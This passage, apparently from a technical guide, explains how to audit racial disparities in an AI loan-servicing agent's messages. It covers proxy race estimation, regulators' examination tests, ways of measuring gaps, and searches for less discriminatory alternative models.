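In a separate set of pandemic relief loans whose recipients had reported their race, race judged from a photograph had a correlation of 0.87 with self-reported Black identity, compared with 0.52 for BISG. Perceived race may be more relevant than self-reported race when a lender meets applicants or sees their pictures, but it is less relevant to an agent that reads only text.

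Greenwald and colleagues also suggest why the errors might favor lenders. If regulators use BISG to measure the gap, a lender can narrow the measured gap by approving more white applicants who have surnames common among Black people or live in Black neighborhoods. Their results fit this explanation but do not prove that lenders did this deliberately.

A servicer could make the same mistake while trying to fix its agent. Suppose the agent in the two-cell example reacts to dialect, and the servicer responds by having it mention the plan to an extra 6% of all borrowers in the first cell. Both cells now have a rate of 68%, so weights, the cut-off and the regression all show no gap. But within each cell, the agent still tells Black borrowers about the plan less often than white borrowers, and the true gap remains 6.4 points.

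Auditors often use regression to compare borrowers after allowing for other factors, and errors in estimated race affect those results too. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. They assigned each voter to the most probable racial group, then compared the results with those for self-reported race.

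The gap between Black and white voters' monthly premiums was $3.42 when measured with estimated race, larger than the true gap of $2.66. About 22% of the people labeled Black were white, and including them pulled the group's average premium toward the white average. By itself, this mixing would have reduced the gap to $1.71. The measured gap was larger instead because both the premiums and the errors in the labels depended on ZIP code, much as in the two-cell example where the agent reacts to name and address.

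After Xin and colleagues controlled for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of each ZIP code, the two measures of race still gave different gaps, $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with estimated race. The adjusted gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters were almost the same under both measures. So an auditor who compares similarly situated borrowers still needs to consider how errors in estimated race could affect the comparison.

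### The Ally dispute

In December 2013, the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered the auto lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers and $18 million in penalties. Ally let car dealers add a markup to the interest rate on the loans it bought from them. The agencies alleged that the markups were higher for Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers than for white borrowers. Ally had no record of the borrowers' race, so the agencies estimated it with BISG. Similar cases followed against Honda's finance company and Fifth Third Bank in 2015, and Toyota's finance company in 2016.

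Critics argued that such estimates couldn't support a penalty of that size. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk science" in the title of a 2015 report. The critics had some evidence. Xin and colleagues recount that Baines and Courchane tested BISG on mortgage data in a 2014 study for a lenders' trade association and found that it overstated racial gaps. Zhang, the economist at the federal bank regulator, later found the same. In 2018 Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on how fair lending law applied to lenders that buy loans from dealers.

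Mortgage results can't show whether the Ally estimate was too high, because the errors depend on how the gap arises. Mortgage approvals vary between neighborhoods partly because incomes do, which leads cut-offs to overstate racial gaps. Car dealers usually meet their buyers, and may have charged Black buyers higher markups wherever those buyers lived. In that case, weights and cut-offs would have understated the gap, while a regression on probabilities would have been about right. If dealers in Black neighborhoods instead charged everyone more, the cut-off and the regression would both have overstated it.

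A 2021 simulation by the consultant Richard Pace, which Fisher and colleagues describe, supports this distinction. A regression on BISG probabilities measured the gap accurately when a fee depended directly on race, but not when the fee depended on the income of the borrower's neighborhood. Fisher and colleagues note that the CFPB explained in its 2014 paper how it calculated the probabilities, but not how it turned them into estimates of disparity. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether those estimates were too high or too low.

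Overstating the gap would have made Ally pay for harm that didn't happen, and understating it would have left some borrowers without full compensation. In the two-cell example with dialect, equal treatment would have meant telling another 100 of the 1,000 Black borrowers about the plan, but the weighted estimate of that number is 36.

### Bounds on the true gap

An auditor can calculate every gap consistent with the records instead of choosing an assumption. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) show how in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. They argue that an auditor generally can't identify a single true gap from surnames and addresses alone, and they call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious".

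In the dialect example, the auditor knows that the agent told 620 borrowers in the first cell and 680 in the second about the plan, but not which ones. Only 200 people in the first cell are white, so between 420 and 620 of the borrowers told there are Black. In the second cell, the agent could have told anywhere from none to all of the 200 Black borrowers. Between 42% and 82% of all Black borrowers could therefore have heard about the plan. The gap could be as large as 46 points in favor of white borrowers or 34 points in favor of Black borrowers.

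Such a wide range is useless for deciding whether the agent has a problem, but it shows how much the other estimates depend on assumptions. The range narrows if the race probabilities are closer to 0% or 100%, or if nearly everyone in a cell gets the same outcome. Kallus and colleagues also show how to narrow it with mild assumptions, for example that rates don't change abruptly between similar cells.

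Stronger assumptions give a more useful range. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, developed a way to bound the gap in audit rates between Black and other American taxpayers, whose race the tax authority doesn't record. Translated to the servicing example, the true gap lies between the weighted estimate and the regression on probabilities if two conditions hold:

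- Among borrowers with the same estimated probability, Black borrowers hear about the plan less often on average.
- Among borrowers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black hear about it less often on average.

In the example where the agent reacts to both kinds of cue, this gives a range of 4.8 to 13.3 points, which contains the true gap of 8. The range is reliable only when the conditions hold. In Chen and colleagues' example of a lender that favors the disadvantaged group within each neighborhood, the first condition fails, and the true gap of 10 points is below the weighted estimate of 18.4.

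Elzayn and colleagues applied their method to about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. They found that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than the rate for other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. That range is wide, but both ends show a higher rate for Black taxpayers. The bounds by Kallus and colleagues could not show which group faced more audits.

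Name-swap tests can provide some evidence about the two conditions. If dialect lowers the rate when the name and address stay the same, that supports the first condition. If a name or address common among Black people lowers the rate when everything else stays the same, that supports the second. But staff edits and differences in payment history also affect the messages borrowers receive, so the tests can't establish either condition for the servicer's records.

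### Checking against self-reported race

The best evidence about the conditions comes from people whose race the auditor knows. Elzayn and colleagues matched some taxpayers to other government records that contained self-reported race, and the results supported both of their conditions.

The matched group can be small compared with the full dataset. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) tested a similar method on 150,000 voter records, with race labels for only 1% of them. It used the 1,500 labeled records to check the conditions and all 150,000 to calculate the bounds.

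The auto-loan servicer could ask a random sample of its borrowers to report their race voluntarily, under the exception in Regulation B for creditors that test their own compliance. Counsel should approve the wording and timing first. The request should explain that the answer won't affect the borrower's account. The replies need the same protection as the race estimates, and Xin and colleagues also recommend having trusted third parties hold this kind of data.

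Borrowers who are behind on payments may not want to answer a questionnaire from the company they owe, and those who do reply may be people who read their messages and get on well with the servicer. The auditor should compare respondents with nonrespondents on payment history, estimated race and whether their message mentioned the plan. If the two groups differ, the auditor can give more weight to respondents who resemble the nonrespondents, but this can't correct for differences that aren't in the records.

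Sample size is the other limit. If 1,500 borrowers reply and 300 of them are Black, the gap measured from their answers alone has a standard error of about 3 points when roughly 70% of borrowers hear about the plan. That is too imprecise to detect a three-point gap, and checking for differences among borrowers with the same estimated probability is harder still. The sample is better suited to checking whether the probabilities are too high or too low for this servicer's borrowers, and it can also reveal a large violation of the conditions.

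### Reporting several estimates

The auditor should report the weighted estimate, the regression on probabilities, and the evidence about which cues the agent uses. Suppose the weighted gap between Black borrowers and everyone else is 3 points. If the estimated probabilities are about as accurate as in the CFPB's mortgage data, the regression would give a gap of roughly 6 points. If the name-swap tests and the self-reported data both support the two conditions, the auditor can report a gap of 3 to 6 points. If the tests show that the agent reacts strongly to names and addresses but not to dialect, the true gap is probably nearer 3, as long as payment history and staff edits don't add much to it.

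Each end of the range also needs a margin for random error. The regression doubles the weighted gap in this case, so its margin is also twice as wide. An ordinary confidence interval around the weighted estimate doesn't cover the errors described here, and collecting another year of messages would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the true gap. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, which concluded that bias is probably a bigger problem than random error in estimates based on BISG.

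If the servicer or a regulator also wants results from a cut-off, the auditor should report results for at least two cut-offs and state how many borrowers each one excludes. The dated document should list all these estimates before anyone calculates them.

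## Applying regulators' tests to servicing records

Whether, and how strongly, a gap in treatment between groups of borrowers points to discrimination depends on what caused it, which borrowers are compared and which differences between them the comparison accounts for. Courts and bank regulators developed tests of these questions for loan decisions, and an auditor can adapt them to servicing messages.

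In the examples here, the auditor knows every borrower's race, so errors in estimated race don't complicate the arithmetic. The agent wrote to 1,000 Black and 1,000 white borrowers and told 62% of the Black borrowers and 68% of the white borrowers about the hardship plan.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

The claimant in a disparate-impact case first identifies a specific practice and shows that it caused a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the practice may be illegal if an alternative would meet the same need with a smaller disparity. The CFPB no longer accepts this theory under ECOA, but it remains available for home loans and under some state laws.

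With a servicing agent, the practice being tested could be the model, the servicer's instructions, a policy the agent has to follow, or the whole system. An auditor can narrow this down by rerunning the agent on the same 2,000 files and changing one part at a time. Suppose an unchanged rerun reproduces the six-point gap. Removing the rule that the agent may mention the plan only to borrowers with online accounts cuts the gap to two points. Restoring that rule and deleting the instruction to "prioritize reliable payers" cuts it only to five. The auditor would then name the online-account rule as the practice. The reductions need not add up to six points, because the parts can interact.

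The servicer's choice of model can also be the practice at issue. If a different model given the same instructions and rules produces a one-point gap, the choice of model accounts for most of the disparity.

Sometimes nobody can separate the effects of an AI system's parts, for instance because the vendor won't allow reruns. Federal employment law lets a claimant treat an inseparable decision process as a single practice. ECOA has no such provision, so a servicer could object that "the AI system" isn't a specific enough practice to challenge. That objection would sound weak if the servicer had refused to run the comparison itself. Any part of the gap in outcomes that comes from borrowers' names belongs in a disparate-treatment claim instead, where a business need is no defense.

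Sources disagree about which business needs can justify a disparity. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, adopted in 2009 by the federal bank and credit union regulators (the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA), require a justification that is "manifest" rather than hypothetical, and list cost and profitability as possibly relevant. By contrast, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) finds that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for disparities in lending, and that a federal court in Massachusetts rejected an appeal to "market forces" in 2008.

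The registration rule might save postage, but it has little to do with creditworthiness. A servicer would therefore cite the regulators' manual, and a borrower would cite the court decisions. The servicer will have a stronger case if it can document how much the rule saves.

### How examiners compare files

The interagency procedures prohibit treating borrowers differently "in servicing a loan or invoking default remedies". Examiners start by choosing a "focal point", a combination of a loan product, a market, a decision center, a period and two groups to compare. For the auto-loan servicer, one focal point would be the agent's first messages to Black and white borrowers who fell 30 days behind this year.

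If there are few enough files, examiners compare them by hand. They concentrate on marginal applicants, who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because these cases leave the most room for discretion and extra help. *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes a technique called benchmark and overlap.

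Suppose the servicer's policy favors mentioning the plan to people who have lost income and used to pay on time. The examiner ranks the Black borrowers who weren't told about the plan by how strongly the policy supported telling them. The strongest case, a man who reported losing his job after three years of punctual payments, becomes the benchmark. The examiner then looks for weaker cases among the white borrowers who were told, such as someone with a poor payment record who gave no reason for missing a payment. Each weaker case is an overlap that the servicer has to explain. The examiner also compares the overlaps with the other Black borrowers on the list.

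The handbook's sample sizes are for loan approvals, but they give a sense of the work involved. At the volumes in the example, examiners would review 75 to 150 files from the 380 Black borrowers the agent didn't tell, and 100 to 300 from the 680 white borrowers it did tell.

The OCC tells examiners to treat a clear instance of unequal treatment as a potential violation even if they have compared only two files. A single pair is weaker evidence about an agent whose messages vary from run to run, so the auditor should rerun both files many times before drawing a conclusion.

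Examiners also test the bank's explanations, and several of their rules suit agents well:

- **Random inconsistency.** A bank may argue that its decisions vary unpredictably for everyone. Examiners accept this only if the bank shows that similar borrowers in both groups received the better treatment about equally often. They also warn the bank that inconsistent practices create a risk of future violations.
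- **Misunderstanding.** A bank that blames an employee's misunderstanding has to show that it affected both groups. If the agent read "they cut my hours" as a refusal to pay, the servicer needs examples of the same mistake with white borrowers.
- **Reasons found later.** A legitimate reason counts only if the bank relied on it at the time. An explanation that compliance staff work out afterward doesn't qualify, and neither does one that the model produces when someone asks it later.

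For large volumes, the OCC's economists use statistical models instead of comparing files by hand. A smaller file review then checks for data errors and factors the model left out. The handbook warns examiners not to dismiss a statistical result just because the file review found one of these problems. An omitted factor matters more if it is closely correlated with the protected attribute, strongly affects the outcome and operates systematically.

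The handbook's mortgage servicing procedure most closely matches an agent's work. Examiners ask how much discretion employees have in offering relief options, waiving fees and helping with paperwork. They check whether employees follow the written policy, compare outcomes and response times between groups, and review how the bank serves people with limited English. An agent that decides for itself whether to mention a relief plan has the kind of broad discretion that the handbook lists as a risk factor.

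### What examiners have stopped checking

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever possible. The OCC responded in July with a bulletin. *Fair Lending* (2025) says OCC examiners will not "request, review, or conclude on" a bank's disparate-impact risk or the bank's own analysis of it. The OCC also removed the passages on disparate impact from its handbook.

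The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) removed references to disparate impact from its examination manual the next month, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) did the same in its fair lending guide on August 29, according to regreport.info's *‘Disparate impact’ being written out of NCUA exam, supervision processes* (2025). In a 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators urged all three agencies to restore the references.

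Examiners at the CFPB have had the amended Regulation B to work from since July 2026.

These announcements may change examinations less than they appear to. The 2009 procedures never required examiners to plan examinations around disparate impact, although they included instructions for pursuing it if it came up. The OCC's examiners will no longer pursue it even then, so a clean examination is no evidence that a servicer's neutral rules are harmless.

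Regulators are still responsible for policing disparate treatment. The OCC still assesses fair lending risk at every bank and analyzes mortgage data for signs of unequal treatment. At a December 2025 webinar, the Federal Reserve said its examiners were still looking for pricing disparities and stressed the need to monitor discretionary lending practices, according to Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed’s 2025 Interagency Webinar*.

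The OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in routine examinations, including vendor relationships and human oversight, according to a Reuters report cited in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026). Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, told Sexton's publication that he wouldn't be surprised if a regulator demanded every call transcript and ran them all through its own AI. A regulator could do the same with a servicer's message logs.

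### Measuring the size of a gap

Auditors commonly use four measures, which can give quite different impressions of the same records.

| Measure | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | Black borrowers' rate divided by white borrowers' rate | 0.91 |
| Percentage-point gap | White borrowers' rate minus Black borrowers' rate | 6 points |
| Standardized mean difference | Difference in averages divided by the standard deviation | 0.13 |
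| Regression gap with controls | Difference that remains after allowing for other factors | Depends on the controls |

The standardized mean difference is most useful for amounts, such as days of delay or the size of a fee waiver. If messages reach Black borrowers after nine days on average and white borrowers after eight, and delays have a standard deviation of five days, the standardized difference is 0.2.

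A ratio of 0.91 passes the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines on hiring tests that four federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies said they would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They also warned that a smaller difference could count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant.

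Neither ECOA nor Regulation B contains a four-fifths threshold, so passing or failing it does not determine whether a company has violated either one. Coots and colleagues describe the adverse impact ratio as the most common way to assess algorithmic lending, but they consider it weak evidence because groups may differ in creditworthiness.

The ratio can also hide large disparities when rates are high, as they often are in servicing. If an agent told 98% of white borrowers and 80% of Black borrowers about the plan, the ratio would be 0.82, which passes. Yet 20% of Black borrowers would not be told, ten times the share of white borrowers. When rates are very low, a small gap can fail the test. If the agent waived fees for 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the ratio would be 0.5, which fails, although the gap is only one percentage point.

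The rule also takes no account of chance. The standard error of the gap in the main example is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000) ≈ 2.1 points.

The six-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one of every 200 audits. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court wrote that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that chance was responsible. So a gap can pass the four-fifths rule and still be strong evidence that the groups' rates differ.

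Significance depends heavily on the number of borrowers. With 100 in each group, the same rates would be 0.9 standard errors apart. A nonsignificant result like this doesn't prove there is no discrimination, as *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) points out. With 100,000 borrowers in each group, even a half-point gap would be significant. The auditor should report the percentage-point gap with its margin of error, and add the ratio if a regulator or client asks for it.

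### Choosing what to control for

A raw gap includes everyone, even people the servicer may lawfully treat differently. For example, an agent might mention the plan more often to people who are further behind on payments, without considering race.

| Days late | Share the agent told | Black borrowers | White borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 44 | 50% | 600 | 400 |
| 45 to 60 | 80% | 400 | 600 |

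The agent told 300 + 320 = 620 Black borrowers and 200 + 480 = 680 white borrowers. That is the familiar six-point gap, but it disappears when the auditor compares people who are equally late. A regression does this for many factors at once. In its simplest form, it fits

share told = *a* + *b* × (borrower is Black) + *c* × (borrower is 45 to 60 days late),

where *b* is the remaining racial gap. Here *b* is zero. Without the days-late term, it would be −6 points.

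Suppose the first column of the table instead showed a label that the agent itself put in each file, with "uncooperative" in the top row and "cooperative" in the bottom row. The numbers would stay the same, and controlling for the label would again remove the gap. But if the borrowers had all behaved alike and the agent had labeled 60% of Black borrowers and 40% of white borrowers uncooperative, the control would hide the discrimination, because the agent discriminated through the labels.

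No statistical test can distinguish the two cases from these numbers alone, so the auditor has to find out where each variable came from. Loan terms, the due date and payments made before the agent took over are usually safe controls. The agent's summaries, labels, risk notes and recorded reasons for its decisions are unsafe. Staff notes are doubtful too, since a phrase like "hard to understand on phone" may reflect the unequal treatment under investigation.

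Some variables change from one kind to the other over time. If the agent didn't mention the plan in March, the borrower may be further behind in April, so April's days late partly reflect the agent's own conduct. The simplest solution is to measure every control just before the agent's first contact with the borrower.

The choice of controls also depends on the legal theory. An auditor looking for disparate treatment may control for online registration, because registered and unregistered borrowers aren't similarly situated under the servicer's rule. An auditor measuring the rule's disparate impact must leave registration out, because controlling for it would remove the effect being measured. Coots and colleagues similarly point out that if a lending algorithm doesn't use race, a regression that controls for every factor the algorithm uses will correctly show no direct effect of race, however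 much harm the algorithm's criteria do.

The auditor should list the controls in the dated document and report the gap with and without them. If adding a single variable cuts the gap from six points to one, the auditor should examine that variable closely.

### Who reaches the agent

The agent's own logs leave out everyone it never wrote to. Suppose 1,000 white borrowers and 1,000 Black borrowers are late on their payments. Employees phone some of them before the agent contacts them, and tell everyone they reach about the plan. They reach 200 white borrowers but only 50 Black borrowers. The agent then writes to the rest and tells 60% of the remaining borrowers in each group about the plan. Its logs show no gap, yet 680 white borrowers and 620 Black borrowers heard about the plan.

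The audit should therefore start from everyone who fell 30 days behind and follow each person to an outcome, whether the agent or an employee contacted them. The auditor can then analyze the agent's caseload separately. Looking only at that caseload can also suggest a disparity the agent did not cause. If employees take the hardest cases and most of those involve white borrowers, the agent may appear to treat Black borrowers worse only because the white borrowers left in its caseload have easier cases.

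Earlier decisions affect the caseload too. If car dealers charged Black buyers higher interest, some of those buyers will have fallen behind only because their payments were larger. They may have better payment histories than the white borrowers in the same caseload, and so a stronger claim to help. Even if the agent tells Black and white borrowers about the plan at the same rate, it could then be holding Black borrowers to a higher standard.

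### Tests based on later repayment

An outcome test checks whether a servicer held one group to a higher standard by comparing what happened after its decisions. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea in 1957. If Black borrowers who receive extensions catch up on their payments more often than white borrowers who receive them, the servicer may have held Black borrowers to a higher standard when granting extensions.

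The comparison can mislead even if the standard is the same for everyone. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Approved borrowers repay 71% of the time in one group and 64% in the other, only because the first group has more people well above the threshold. This problem is known as inframarginality.

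Gaebler and Goel's solution is to compare both decisions and outcomes. Their test indicates discrimination against a group only if it receives favorable decisions less often and also does better afterward. If everyone faces the same standard, a group with better prospects should normally have both more approvals and better results, so fewer approvals combined with better results suggest that the group faces a higher standard. For example, suppose an agent grants extensions to 30% of the Black borrowers who ask and 40% of the white borrowers who ask. Six months later, 80% of the Black borrowers who received extensions are up to date, compared with 72% of the white borrowers who did. The test would indicate discrimination against Black borrowers. The test is inconclusive when the group with fewer approvals also does worse afterward.

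The proof requires that a given group's share of people either only rises or only falls as the estimated chance of success rises. This is plausible when success is about equally hard to predict in both groups. In the paper's example of how the test can fail, a lender applies the same 50% bar to both groups and approves 38% of one and 50% of the other, with repayment rates of 67% and 62%. The test wrongly finds discrimination because good and bad risks are easier to tell apart in the first group. Something similar could happen if an agent had long email histories for one group of borrowers and almost nothing for another.

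Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data from lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches, and found that it held approximately. In simulations based on those data, the test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies searched Black people on weaker evidence than they searched white people, and that 32 agencies did the same to Hispanic people. The ordinary outcome test suggested bias against white people in about a third of the agencies, which conflicts with most other research.

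The test suits decisions to grant extensions better than decisions to mention a plan, because a mention has almost no downside for the lender and the borrower decides whether to apply. The later outcome must also be free of bias. If the agent sends Black borrowers fewer reminders after granting an extension, more of them will miss payments, which could hide the higher standard they had to meet to get the extension. A finding of discrimination also doesn't show how much the standards differed.

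### An audit of a fintech lender

In their December 2025 audit of an American online lending platform, Coots and colleagues compared profits across groups instead of repayment rates. If a lender sets interest rates accurately, riskier borrowers pay more and loans should be about equally profitable across groups. If one group's loans are more profitable, that group is probably paying too much for its risk.

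The team analyzed 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and had every variable the platform used to estimate risk. It estimated race with BISG and sex from first names. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned annual returns of 8.3% to 8.8%, compared with 7.7% for loans to Black borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for loans to men. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men therefore received favorable prices, and women paid too much.

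Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform had aimed for higher returns from them, so a lender's willingness to accept lower returns from safer borrowers would not explain the gaps. Similar gaps remained when the team estimated returns as if everyone had accepted the first offer, which suggests that the gaps did not arise because Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around.

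Errors in the risk estimates were the most likely cause. The platform withheld its risk score, so the team built a substitute from the same variables. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and sex corrected these errors but barely improved the model's overall ability to rank borrowers by risk, from 0.665 to 0.667 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A model can therefore have a good overall accuracy score and still misestimate risk for particular groups.

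Correcting the score in this way would have lowered approvals of Black applicants by three percentage points and raised approvals of women by 1.5 points. It would also have been illegal, because a lender may not use race or sex to set credit terms.

The audit covered only loans the platform had made, so a lender that turned away Black applicants at random but charged the rest fairly would pass. Errors in the BISG estimates may also have made the racial gap look smaller than it was.

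The check on risk scores can be applied directly to hardship plans, although profit is a poor measure of whether borrowers are told about them. If the agent uses a score that predicts who will catch up without help, the auditor can compare Black and white borrowers with the same score. If a larger share of the Black borrowers fall further behind, the score underestimates their need, and an agent that relies on it will offer them the plan too rarely.

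### Reading the two routes together

An auditor can estimate how much of the gap in the records comes from names by rerunning the agent on the 2,000 real files with names drawn at random from a single list. If the gap between the Black and white borrowers in those files shrinks from six points to four, names account for about two points, and rules, payment histories and other cues account for the rest. Subtracting the name-swap test's gap from the gap in the records wouldn't give this estimate, because the two measure different things.

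In the table, "no gap" means that the whole confidence interval falls within the equivalence margin.

| Name-swap test | Records | Likeliest explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap in the same direction | The agent reacts to names, and the effect reaches borrowers. Other causes may add to it | Rerun the real files with random names and see how far the gap shrinks |
| Gap | No gap | Staff edits or another rule offset the agent's drafts, or errors in estimated race hide the gap | Compare drafts with sent messages, and recheck the race estimates |
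| No gap | Gap | A neutral rule, or a lawful difference such as days late that the comparison left out | Add controls from before the agent's first contact, then remove the rules one at a time |
| No gap | No gap | The agent and the servicer's rules treat the groups about equally on this outcome | Test other cues, such as dialect, and include borrowers whom employees handled |

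## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

After an audit traces a gap to a practice, the servicer needs a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same business need with a smaller disparity. The last step of a disparate-impact case is to decide whether one exists. Business need is not a defense for any part of the gap that comes from borrowers' names, so the servicer should remove that part even if the replacement performs worse.

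### Who has to produce the alternative

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) shows how the law on who must find the alternative has shifted over fifty years. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required the employer to prove that there were "no acceptable alternative policies or practices" with a smaller racial effect. In *Albemarle* (1975), the Supreme Court remarked that a worker could still win by pointing to a better alternative after the employer justified its test. Courts mostly came to expect the worker to find the alternative, and Congress wrote a version of that approach into employment law in 1991.

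Housing and credit regulators have also been inconsistent about who must prove whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. HUD's 2013 regulation put the burden on the person suing, so that neither side would have to prove a negative. In credit, the NCUA wrote in 1995 that a lender would have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative was available. The Federal Reserve had proposed similar wording a few months earlier but withdrew it after commenters objected. The regulators' 2009 examination procedures suggest that the burden falls on the person suing.

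Lending cases have resolved little about less discriminatory alternatives. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) point out in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that courts rarely reach the question and that regulators' cases usually settle before anyone argues about it.

Black and colleagues propose that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before deploying predictive models. Developers already build and compare many versions of a model, whereas a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the means to do so. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a servicing agent. Marisol Vega can't rerun the agent that wrote to her, but the servicer could test several versions of it in a week.

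### How closely it has to match

In *Watson* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost matters, but only a minority of the Court joined that part of the opinion. A majority adopted this view in *Wards Cove* on June 5, 1989. Congress rejected the decision two years later by restoring the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, but that law was also unclear.

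Some courts have since asked for an "equally effective" alternative in employment cases, while the federal employment regulator suggested in 2023 that "comparably effective" was enough. HUD expressly rejected an equal-effectiveness requirement for housing. In credit, regulators have used at least three phrases in their documents, including "equally effective" and "approximately equally effective".

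Courts also treat costs inconsistently. The *Lorillard* court held that avoiding some administrative expense doesn't justify discrimination, but other courts have rejected expensive alternatives, especially when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity. In its cases against Honda's and Toyota's auto finance companies, the CFPB named three alternatives to each company's markup policy, all of which would have cost the lender interest revenue. Those cases settled, so they are evidence of what a regulator once expected but don't show what a court would order.

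Courts agree that whoever proposes an alternative needs evidence that it would reduce the disparity. Without that evidence, a proposal to write fairer instructions is not enough, whether it comes from the servicer or a borrower.

### Why credit models often have alternatives

Two credit models can be equally accurate even though one favors a group much more than the other does. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans, and 30 in each group would repay. Model A wrongly rejects 10 women who would repay and wrongly approves 10 men who would default, so it approves 20 women and 40 men. Model B wrongly rejects five applicants and wrongly approves five in each group, so it approves 30 women and 30 men. Both models classify 80 of the 100 applicants correctly and approve 10 who would default. A lender that looked only at accuracy could easily choose model A.

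Models that predict about equally well can differ in the size of their disparities, which is an example of what researchers call model multiplicity. To take advantage of it, developers change the inputs, settings or predicted outcome, measure each version's accuracy and disparity, and pick the version with the smallest disparity among those that predict about equally well. Black and colleagues describe how researchers working with tax data reduced a disparity without having to collect new data, by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had committed fraud.

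Gillis and colleagues made the search more systematic with software that covers every linear model, meaning one that adds up weighted inputs and approves anyone whose total is above a cut-off. The software keeps only models that reject no more good borrowers, and approve no more bad ones, than the lender's own model. Among those, it searches for the one with the smallest gap between groups in the share of good borrowers rejected. If no linear model qualifies, the software can prove it, which would help a lender defend itself.

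They ran 18 audits across three public datasets, two kinds of baseline model and three market conditions, and found a less discriminatory alternative every time. For one model of home equity lending, the gap between people with short and long credit histories fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3. On data the search hadn't used, it fell from 10.2 to 2.3, with slightly more false positives and false negatives. Credit history isn't a protected attribute, but lenders sometimes use it as a stand-in for one in internal audits.

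### The Upstart monitorship

The best-documented search for a less discriminatory alternative to a working credit model took place at Upstart, an online lending platform that considers borrowers' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that this practice could disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the platform independently.

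Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of four public reports. The firm found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race, but it found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often. It tried different combinations of inputs and settings and identified an alternative that would probably have reduced the disparity with acceptable trade-offs. Upstart had already updated its model by then, so the firm could only recommend using the same method on later versions.

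The firm's conditions for accepting an alternative would also suit a servicer. The firm would not recommend a model that performed meaningfully worse or failed ordinary validation checks. It also ruled out any model that helped one protected group but created a significant new disparity for another, worsened an existing one, or predicted a group's risk less accurately.

Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's adverse impact ratio falls below 0.90. But Upstart and Relman Colfax could not agree on when an alternative performs worse than the existing model. Relman Colfax estimated the range within which the existing model's performance would probably fall, and treated any alternative inside that range as good enough. Upstart compared the two models' accuracy directly and considered only the uncertainty in the difference. Upstart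 depends on investors trusting its predictions, and it argued that Relman Colfax's method would make them unacceptably inaccurate.

Upstart's comparison is more sensitive because chance variation that affects both models cancels out, as it does when a name-swap test uses the same files for both names. But a sensitive comparison will also detect losses too small to matter to the business. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might require equal accuracy, but warned that a lender applying such a rule would adopt alternatives "rarely if ever". Developers tune the original model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score at least slightly lower.

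One way to settle this dispute is to look at how much performance loss the lender already tolerates. Some lenders keep using a model until its performance drops by a set amount, such as 5%. Such a lender can't easily argue that a smaller drop is unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity.

### From examiners' orders to voluntary searches

In January 2025, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) described federal examiners directing lenders to search for less discriminatory models, including ones generated by automated testing. The search had to suit the lender's size and risk. At credit card lenders, examiners had found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2025). In its April 2026 rule, the CFPB abandoned the legal basis for ordering such searches.

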